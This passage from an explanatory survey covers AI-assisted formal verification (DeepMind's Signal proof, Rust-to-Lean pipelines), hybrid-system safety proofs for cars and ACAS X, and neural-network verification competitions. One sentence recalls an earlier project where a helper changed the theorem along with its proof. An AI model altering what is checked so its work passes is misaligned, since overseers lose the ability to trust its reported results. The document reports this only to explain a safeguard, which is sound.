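In all four engineering cases, proof took so much work that only a small, critical core could justify it. AI has started to change that. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging app, in four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system they used, which works on compiled machine code.

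The team first needed a model of the machine, so agents wrote Lean definitions of the instructions of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor family, and of registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People then worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications. DeepMind's announcement, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, states that human experts reviewed every specification.

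Prover agents then worked on their own, and their proofs counted only if Lean's kernel accepted them against the approved specification. This guards against the failure in the two-tank project, where a helper changed the theorem along with the proof. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about one percent of the codebase for human review. Lean can check the proofs in the other 99 percent, but it cannot confirm that the agents flagged every definition people needed to review.

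Published counts of the proof's length differ. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over six million lines in its text but "over three million lines" in the short description attached to it. The technical paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues gives about 6.5 million. The paper's figure is the one to use because it matches the breakdown in Tom's Hardware, which lists 1.2 million lines for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for showing that the binary behaves as specified. The three-million figure doesn't match either part or the total.

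The theorems concern two pieces of Signal. PQXDH is the handshake by which two people agree on a first secret key, even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys during the conversation. The agents proved four kinds of property:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the first shared key.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from a contact does come from that contact.
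- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a temporary theft of keys, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh ones.

Cryptographers have two ways to make such claims precise, and the project used both. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption can't be broken without the right key, then considers everything an attacker could do with the encrypted messages and keys they have. A computational proof allows the attacker any efficient algorithm and bounds the probability of success, which is more realistic but harder to do. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The only proof covering a future attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic, and it is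 limited to the secrecy of the handshake.

The binary was a small command-line program, not the Signal app. It set up one-to-one sessions and exchanged messages, and was linked with libsignal, the library that implements the protocol. The library's code was unmodified, but the proof leaves out key generation, as EconoTimes notes. If a phone produced predictable keys, every theorem would still hold, but an attacker could read the messages.

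The guarantee depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine definitions whose correctness Lean cannot check, so people have to check them by reading. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is also three times the length of seL4's C code. The proof also assumes that the low-level cryptographic components behave as specified. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof represents them by contracts, each stating what a component delivers if its inputs are as expected. If a component breaks its contract, the guarantee no longer applies.

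A specification can also be so weak that insecure code satisfies it. To test for this, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. The specification therefore excludes those two bugs, though the team knew about both beforehand. Some press accounts report instead that the altered versions could not be verified, which would be weaker evidence because a prover can also fail on correct code.

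The analysis found no new vulnerabilities in Signal. As Tom's Hardware points out, it would not detect an app that someone had altered to copy messages after decryption, because the encryption would still work as proved.

This project seems to have needed much less expert time than earlier ones. Tom's Hardware compares its four weeks with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but the seL4 and CompCert figures are person-years, and seL4's C code was finished and proved within a few calendar years. If the technical paper's nine authors had all worked full time for four weeks, that would still come to less than one person-year. *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, a UA.News article relaying a report by Ars Technica, adds that Signal's own earlier verification work sped up the project. It also says that DeepMind has not disclosed what the project cost, and nobody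 outside DeepMind can say how much computing it took.

### Source code or binary

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux process running a compiled program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip argues that verifying the binary shrinks the trusted base, because the result holds even if the compiler has bugs. The approach also works for any programming language.

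Other teams translate source code into Lean, which keeps the proofs closer to what programmers read but requires trusting both the translator and the compiler. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies this approach to eight pieces of cryptographic code written in Rust and records in unusual detail what the AI did and what people did.

One example comes from Plonky3, a library for producing cryptographic proofs that a computation ran correctly. It works in rounds that shrink a problem by repeated halving, and one function calculates how many halvings the next round performs. Suppose the problem has size 2¹⁰ and must end at 2⁴, another input joins at 2⁷, and each round can perform at most four halvings. The problem is six halvings from the end and three from the next input, so the function returns 3, the smallest of 6, 3 and 4.

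The engineers wrote two theorems, one stating that the result never exceeds the cap and the other that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. In place of each proof, the code had "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, until Aleph, an AI prover from the company Logical Intelligence, proved both theorems in February 2026. For the cap theorem, Aleph proved two small helper lemmas and combined them. It also identified one of the stated assumptions as unnecessary.

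The published form of the theorem about the final size covers only rounds in which no further input is waiting, so it does not apply to the example above, even though the bound holds there too. Lean accepted the proof because it correctly proves the narrower statement.

Aleph and a second prover, Aristotle, reliably handled branches in the code, simple arithmetic and boilerplate from the translation. People still had to find the loop invariants, choose the right algebraic facts from Lean's library and decide what to assume about outside components. Klaus and colleagues admit that two theorems and some informal experiments are a small sample. They also mention that an independent analysis found cases in which Hax, one of their two translators, does not preserve the meaning of the Rust code. In such cases, a correct Lean proof would be about a different program. They kept to simple functions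 for which they consider Hax reliable.

In a larger project, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. The borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data in unsafe ways. Lean's developers report that the project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If the estimate is right, the project took about a quarter of the time it would have otherwise. Claude repaired proofs and filled in routine cases, and Sergey devised the new proof strategies.

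### Is specification the bottleneck now?

Several of these teams have concluded that proof is no longer the hard part. Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's researchers as writing that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also place the bottleneck in specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They worked on the Rust pipeline and are employed by a company that sells verification, so they are not independent sources.

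The claim is convincing for the Signal project, and it reverses the older pattern, in which the proof took far more work than the specification. Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months on seL4's abstract specification and 11 person-years on the proof specific to that kernel. If AI makes the proof nearly effortless, the remaining work is deciding what to prove.

Proof may still be the bottleneck for teams without DeepMind's agents and computing budget. *ProofCoder* (2026) compares AI systems on 200 lemmas from a software-verification competition. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, an existing system, AutoRocq, proved 43 percent of them at an average of 68 cents a lemma. A system that works one proof command, or tactic, at a time proved 55.5 percent with the same model. Its success depended heavily on the kind of lemma, as it proved 73 percent of those about integer overflow but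 only 48 percent of those about loop invariants. These figures understate what the best systems can do, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and AutoRocq does substantially better with the newer GPT-6 Sol.

Unlike a failed proof, a weak specification can go unnoticed. Lean's developers describe how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. This theorem is useful, but a program that only copies files unchanged would also satisfy it, even though most users would probably accept it as the definition of correct compression. The theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller or to follow the format that other programs expect. The evidence that the AI's version meets those requirements is that it also passed zlib's test suite.

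The problem grows when AI also writes the code. Agents produce code faster than people can review it, so in *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), they wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. If nobody reads the code, people may be able to notice that the program does the wrong thing only by reading the specification.

AI can help to write specifications too, and formalising a program often reveals bugs before anyone proves anything. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude formalise one of the company's software libraries. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call the result genuine but add that such a run does not show that the code is correct, since the model chose what to check.

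Cryptography is also a good place to start, because its researchers have spent decades defining secrecy and authentication, and its algorithms have published standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project that can use those standards as the specification for optimised code that looks quite different from them. Even so, specification took most of the effort on Signal.

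DeepMind's researchers suggest medical-device firmware and power-grid software as later targets, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). No standard defines correct behaviour for a new insulin pump as exactly as a cryptographic standard defines a cipher. The pump's specification would have to include how a patient's blood sugar responds to a dose, which nobody can derive from the machine code.

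## Proving that a moving system stays safe

The software in an insulin pump makes decisions at intervals, but the patient's blood sugar changes continuously. A system that combines stepwise decisions with continuous change is a hybrid system, and every machine that moves under computer control is one. The water tank was an easy case because its level changed at a constant rate between measurements. A car's position depends on its speed, which also changes, so the controller has to predict further ahead.

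### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a car is driving at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres away. At least once every T seconds, its controller decides whether to accelerate, at a rate of at most A, or brake, at a rate of at least B. The question is when it can safely accelerate.

In the worst case, the car accelerates at A for the full T seconds and then brakes at only B.

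1. While accelerating, it covers vT + ½AT² metres, and its speed rises to v + AT.
2. A car that brakes at B from a speed u takes u/B seconds to stop, at an average speed of u/2, so it covers u²/(2B) metres. Here u is v + AT.

The controller may therefore accelerate only if

d ≥ vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/(2B),

and must brake otherwise. With v = 20 m/s, T = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², the car needs 10.25 metres for the first stage and 44.1 for the second, or 54.35 metres in all.

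The invariant behind this rule is d ≥ v²/(2B), which means the car always has room to stop. It holds at the start by assumption. If the controller accelerates, the rule guarantees that the invariant still holds T seconds later. It also holds at every earlier moment, because the car has covered less ground and is moving more slowly. If the controller brakes, the invariant holds because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap. In the tightest case the car stops touching the obstacle, so a designer would add a margin.

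On a wet road, B might drop to 3.5 m/s², and the required distance becomes 10.25 + 63 = 73.25 metres. A controller that still assumes 5 m/s² may accelerate when the obstacle is 54.35 metres away. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 44.1 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). The theorem is still true, but it covers only cars that can brake at 5 m/s² or more.

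### Differential dynamic logic

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic puts such arguments in a form that software can check. It describes a system as a hybrid program, whose building blocks Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, set out in detail. With S standing for the right-hand side of the car's rule, the program for the car is:

```
( ( ?(d ≥ S); a := *; ?(0 ≤ a ≤ A)
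    ∪
    a := *; ?(a ≤ −B) );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T }
)*
```

A question mark introduces a test, and a run that fails it is discarded. The command a := * sets a to any value, and ∪ offers a choice between two branches. The braces contain the laws of motion, where d′ is the rate at which d changes, and the part after & limits how long the motion may continue. Here the car cannot roll backwards, and the controller must run again within T seconds. The final star repeats the whole program any number of times.

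The safety theorem is

v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B) → [car] d ≥ 0,

where [car] means "after every run of the car program". The motion may stop at any instant, so the theorem covers every moment of the drive.

If no choice passes its test, discarding the failed runs leaves none, and any claim about "every run" is trivially true. The car program avoids this problem because the braking branch is always available.

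The logic can prove facts about motion without solving the equations of motion, many of which have no solution that can be written as a formula. For the car, the spare distance d − v²/(2B) changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B). If the car brakes at exactly B, this rate is zero and the spare distance stays constant. If the car brakes harder, the spare distance grows, so in either case it cannot become negative.

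KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Like Isabelle, it has a small kernel that must check every step. Proofs usually reduce to questions about polynomials over the real numbers, which are decidable but slow to settle when there are many variables.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

The spare distance is an instance of a general method. Let x stand for the whole state of a system that moves according to x′ = f(x). A barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced in 2004, is a function h that satisfies three inequalities:

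- h(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state,
- h(x) > 0 in every unsafe state,
- ∇h(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 in every state the model allows.

The expression ∇h(x)·f(x) is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Since h starts at or below zero and never increases, the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the braking car, h is v²/(2B) − d, the negative of the spare distance.

Checking the third inequality only on the boundary, where h(x) = 0, is unsound. If x′ = 1 and h = x³, the rate of change of h is zero at x = 0, so the check passes, but x still increases past 0 and h becomes positive. A boundary check is sound if it requires the rate to be strictly negative there.

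A Lyapunov function, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the idea in 1892, shows that a system settles at a target state x₀. It satisfies

- V(x₀) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x,
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x other than x₀.

If these conditions hold in some region around the target, a system that starts close enough to the target converges to it. For example, a cruise control might follow v′ = −k(v − 20), with k positive. The function V = (v − 20)² then changes at the rate −2k(v − 20)², which is negative unless the speed is already 20 m/s. This also proves a safety property. Because V never increases, a car within 2 m/s of the target speed stays within 2 m/s of it.

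As with a SAT solver's log, finding a suitable h or V may take a long search, but checking it only requires verifying the inequalities. A program can therefore guess a polynomial or train a neural network to serve as the function, and a separate solver can check the result.

### A table too large to verify

Platzer and colleagues studied a much larger system, ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large passenger aircraft carry. ACAS X gives the pilot only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a zone shaped like a hockey puck around the pilot's own aircraft, which the other aircraft, called the intruder, must not enter.

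The decision logic of ACAS X is a table of scores. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. They attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each advisory, since pilots may come to ignore a system that interrupts them too often. An optimisation program then computed a score for every advisory in each of many sample situations. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the samples and, apart from some corrections, issues the advisory with the best score.

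In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report that the table defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space. A direct proof would have to follow the continuous flight of two aircraft through all of them, which the team judged intractable. A theorem that the advisories always prevent a collision would also be false, because no advisory can help two aircraft that are already too close, head-on and at the same altitude (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*).

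So the team first worked out, without using the table, the situations in which following each advisory is safe. They proved these safe regions correct in KeYmaera X, with symbols in place of numbers, and then compared them with the table. The regions don't depend on how the table was built, so they can be reused for later versions.

### Safe regions

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The weakest response the model allows is a vertical acceleration of g/4, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches that rate. Once the climb is steady, the aircraft has gained about 25t − 39 feet after t seconds. It needs 5.6 seconds to gain the required 100 feet, and the intruder must not come within 500 feet horizontally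 before then. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 4,940 feet away. The weakest response determines this boundary because a pilot who responds faster or climbs more steeply ends up higher.

The safe distance depends heavily on the pilot's reaction time. If the aircraft stays level for 5 seconds before the pilot reacts, the distance grows to about 8,940 feet. If the pilot might instead push downwards at g/3 during those 5 seconds, it grows to about 24,300 feet, or four nautical miles.

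The theorems rest on the following assumptions:

- The pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, or within 3 if the advisory strengthens an earlier one.
- The pilot then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more (g/3 for a strengthened advisory) until the aircraft reaches the advised range, and keeps it there until a new advisory arrives.
- Before complying, or when ACAS X reports "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate up or down, but only within a fixed limit, usually g/2.
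- The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, with a constant rate of climb or descent, and does not react.
- There is only one intruder, and ACAS X knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly.

The 2015 paper justifies the straight-line assumptions by arguing that most planes fly straight most of the time. That is reasonable for cruising flight, but pilots are most likely to manoeuvre during a near collision.

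The natural way to define a safe region is with a quantifier, as in "for every future time t, the intruder is outside the puck". This version is convenient for proofs, but a computer cannot quickly test billions of situations against it. Algorithms can eliminate the quantifier, but with 18 variables they would not finish in a reasonable time. Jeannin and colleagues derived explicit inequalities by hand from the geometry and proved in KeYmaera X that the two versions are equivalent. They had first tried to prove safety from the inequalities alone, which was much harder. Mathematica handled the arithmetic in these proofs, so its algorithm is part of the trusted base.

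### What the comparison found

The ACAS X tables store scores for more than 648 billion combinations of altitude, speed, distance, angle and previous advisory. The team ran the comparison for about eight days on a cluster of ten machines with 48 cores each. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory met it.

The first comparison found about 15 billion counterexamples. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, closing at 200 feet per second and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. If neither aircraft changes its vertical speed, the pilot's passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off after gaining about 70 feet, and the two aircraft pass about 30 feet apart vertically.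 The ACAS X team had found this behaviour independently in simulations and was already correcting it.

The designers regarded many of the other counterexamples as false alarms. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if the danger remains, but the condition required the first advisory to be safe forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a "safeable" advisory as one that is already safe or that a later advisory can make safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could take under the first advisory, then check whether the strongest follow-up would avoid the intruder. Calculating the highest path requires an upper limit on the pilot's response, typically an acceleration of g/2 and a vertical speed of 10,000 feet per minute. In the theorem, the pilot responds at once, but the team added delays for the comparison.

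Between 32 and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. In one, the intruder is 1,500 feet away and 300 feet higher, and both aircraft are descending, the intruder faster. The advisory in the table is to maintain the descent. By the time a second advisory could take effect, seven seconds later, even the strongest available descent is too slow to get clear. An initial advisory to climb, or just to stop descending, would have left the pilot a way to avoid the intruder.

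Fewer counterexamples do not always mean a safer system, because a situation in which no advisory passes the test cannot count as a counterexample. With almost no free acceleration, raising the pilot's delay from 0 to 5 seconds cut the number of counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but it also raised the number of situations with no passing advisory from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion.

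Not all of the counterexamples are real dangers, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Finding no counterexamples in the rest of the table does not prove ACAS X safe either. The comparison covered only the stored samples of one version, run 13, and not the values ACAS X interpolates between them. It also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft. The paper describes the comparison as a thorough test, not a verification. It was useful in practice because it gave the designers specific encounters to examine and a supply of difficult test cases.

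### When the intruder manoeuvres

Pilots who are trying to avoid each other can still get in each other's way, as happened in the 2002 collision over Überlingen. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a game between two pilots who choose independently. Its theorem states that the pilot has a winning strategy, a way of choosing that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. The theorem no longer covers everything the pilot might do while complying.

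The pilot chooses a vertical acceleration first. The intruder can then change its own acceleration, up to a limit c, any number of times. The pilot doesn't know the intruder's acceleration because ACAS X tracks position and velocity but not acceleration. If the advice is to climb, the pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate upwards at g/4 + c until the aircraft are separating at the advised rate, and at c after that. The gap then grows at least as fast as it would against an intruder flying straight, so the earlier safe regions still apply.

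This is a more realistic intruder, but the new models have restrictions of their own:

- The pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate at g/4 + c, so it must be more manoeuvrable than the intruder.
- The pilot has no reaction delay. In the models with follow-up advisories, the pilot also has to notice at once when the rate of separation leaves the advised range.
- Only one of the seven theorems allows the intruder to manoeuvre horizontally. It may vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, but it may not turn round and give chase. No theorem allows it to manoeuvre both horizontally and vertically.

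The advised rate in these models is also relative to the intruder. A pilot who climbs at 1,500 feet per minute can still collide with an intruder that is climbing too. The winning strategy avoids this by continuing to accelerate, which no aircraft can do for long. If c is g/10, doing so for 20 seconds adds more than 3,800 feet per minute to the climb rate, and the basic model doesn't limit that rate. The result is therefore best read as a guarantee for short encounters with a pilot or autopilot that follows the strategy closely.

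The extra realism also made the arithmetic harder. The simplest of the seven proofs has 163 steps, and KeYmaera X checks it in 18 seconds. With follow-up advisories and an intruder that manoeuvres vertically, the proof has 2,782 steps and takes 23 minutes to check.

### Automating and reusing the proofs

Deriving the explicit inequalities by hand was one of the most laborious parts of the ACAS X work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin, 2022) automates this step using a geometric observation. When a rectangle moves up and to the right without rotating, its top-left and bottom-right corners trace the edges of the area it sweeps. An obstacle between these two curves is in the rectangle's path.

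If the rectangle dips and then rises, the pair of corners that bounds the area it sweeps changes at the lowest point. There, the rectangle's flat bottom extends beyond the curves traced by the corners. A test that used only those curves could wrongly classify a dangerous obstacle as safe, so the method also checks the whole rectangle at each such point. The program handles polygonal vehicles moving in two dimensions, and it fully automated results that had required considerable manual proof in two earlier papers. The method automates only the conversion into inequalities, so engineers still have to prove that the aircraft stays on the correct side of the assumed path.

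Design changes also cause repeated work. Prebet and Platzer reduce it with differential refinement logic, an existing extension of differential dynamic logic. In this logic, KeYmaera X can prove that a new hybrid program refines the old one, so the old safety proof carries over. For example, an engineer could limit the car to gentle acceleration near a school without proving the braking rule again. The old proof would not cover weaker brakes, because they add behaviour that the old program excluded.

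A harmless-looking edit to a model can reduce what a safety proof covers. Suppose an engineer adds "?x = 0; x := 1" to the car's loop, where x is a new variable that nothing else uses. The first round passes the test and sets x to 1, so the second round fails it. The model then contains no drive longer than one round, and a proof that every run is safe doesn't cover the rest of the journey. Prebet and Platzer guard against this by stating each kind of edit as a formula that must be proved, including the conditions under which a new variable is harmless.

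## Verifying neural networks

Engineers have trained neural networks to approximate score tables like the one in ACAS X, because a network takes up far less memory. A program can check every entry in a table one by one, but it cannot check a network's output for every input this way, because there are infinitely many combinations of real-valued inputs.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the total. The most common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative total with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

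To verify a network f, engineers choose a region X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and ask:

Does f(x) lie in Y for every x in X?

For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. Y would contain the outputs that rank "stop sign" first. Researchers call this property local robustness.

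### Neurons as logical formulas

A ReLU neuron with total z and output y satisfies

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z).

Suppose the property to verify is that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. In a ReLU network, a ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative ("off") and otherwise outputs its input unchanged ("on"). The rest of the network is a set of linear equations. If linear inequalities describe X and Y, a solver can search for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

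Once we fix which neurons are on and off, only linear inequalities remain, which are easy to solve. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, showed that the verification problem is NP-complete.

The reason is that a network can encode any propositional formula. Take the four clauses from the SAT example: "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". When p and q are 0 or 1, this network counts the clauses they break:

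s = ReLU(1 − p − q) + ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(p + q − 1).

For instance, the first term is 1 only if p and q are both 0. Inputs can also be fractions, however, and s is 0 at p = q = ½. A second output detects this:

r = p − ReLU(2p − 1) + q − ReLU(2q − 1).

For p between 0 and 1, p − ReLU(2p − 1) is the distance from p to the nearest whole number, so r is 0 only if p and q are both whole. An input with s = 0 and r = 0 therefore exists exactly when the four clauses are satisfiable. The same construction works for any formula, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every SAT problem.

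### Bounding and splitting

A small network shows how verifiers cope in practice. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval bound propagation computes a range for each neuron in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the intervals don't record that the two neurons can never both be on.

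Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ restores that information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first neuron is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 and the property holds.

Linear bound propagation can avoid some splits by keeping track of the inputs. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line

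ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, leaving y ≤ 1 without any split. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU(z), and a program can adjust α to get the tightest result. The α in the name of the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to this parameter.

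Verifying the clause network requires splits even with linear bounds. The upper bound allows ReLU(2p − 1) to be as large as p, so p = q = ½ still looks like a counterexample. After splits on the signs of 2p − 1 and 2q − 1, each of the four cases allows r = 0 at only one point, a corner of the square. Each corner violates one clause, so no counterexample is left.

Branch and bound combines these steps:

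1. Compute bounds for the region. If they prove the property there, stop.
2. Otherwise, search the region for a counterexample, for instance by changing the input in whatever direction moves the output fastest towards a violation.
3. If none turns up, divide the region or split on a neuron, and repeat the procedure for each part.

In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every split, but a neuron whose total keeps the same sign throughout the region needs no split. In the small network, if x₁ is at least 0.8 and x₂ is at most 0.2, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off. Interval arithmetic then gives the exact output range, 0.6 to 1.

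### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong left and right turns, and the system selects the option with the lowest score.

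*Reluplex* tested ten properties of these networks, including requirements that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, and that it give that advice if the intruder is far away.

The Reluplex solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the mismatch later. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if necessary, and often it isn't. This let the solver handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It proved most of the properties it was tested on and found counterexamples to others, but some runs took days and some never finished.

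These networks are now a standard test at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The test checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, making 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved every case in 2025, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. Some of the gain since 2017 comes from faster hardware.

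These proofs cover every point in the input region, whereas the comparison with the ACAS X table covered only stored samples. But they establish less about the flight's safety, because a network that never advises "clear of conflict" in front of an approaching aircraft may still advise the wrong turn. Ruling that out would require safe regions like those Jeannin and colleagues derived.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

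Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the other seven teams' tools on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, with networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got none for "unknown". The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

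α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,567 points out of a possible 1,600. NeuralSAT, which adds clause learning from SAT solvers, scored 1,430. PyRAT, which uses abstract interpretation, came third with 1,228, followed by CORA (987), NNV (796), nnenum (740) and SobolBox (593).

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a larger competition, with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344 points out of 2,400. It answered 94 percent of the regular questions (3,164 of 3,373).

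Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Bak is also one of the competition's organisers, but a program scores the answers, and the judges recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck.

The 94 percent is less impressive given that SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, answered 46 percent of the questions. SuperSimple tries a quick search for counterexamples, then linear bounds with no splitting. The tool builders also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the regular track, so the totals cover problems that experts chose to study rather than a sample of networks in use.

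### Why parameter count misleads

The 2025 results show little connection between the size of a network and the difficulty of verifying it:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 91.3% |
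| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can split a region with two or five dimensions into small pieces, but a region with thousands of dimensions would need far too many. The input count can still overstate the difficulty. For example, some of the 18 questions about VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves the verifier few dimensions to split.

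The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, but their questions allow every pixel to change. Transformers also multiply computed values together, and straight lines bound a product only loosely. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made it harder by removing images that a simple method could already verify and those for which an attack easily found a counterexample. The success rate on ordinary images would therefore be higher than 62.5 percent.

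The size of the region also matters a lot. In MetaRoom, the network must still recognise the object in view when a robot's camera moves slightly. The best tool in 2025 solved every question, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the proofs do not cover a camera that shakes by a centimetre.

Networks trained for larger regions also perform worse. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of ten kinds of object. One network, trained for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, classifies 83.5 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove it correct and robust to such changes on 66.0 percent. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

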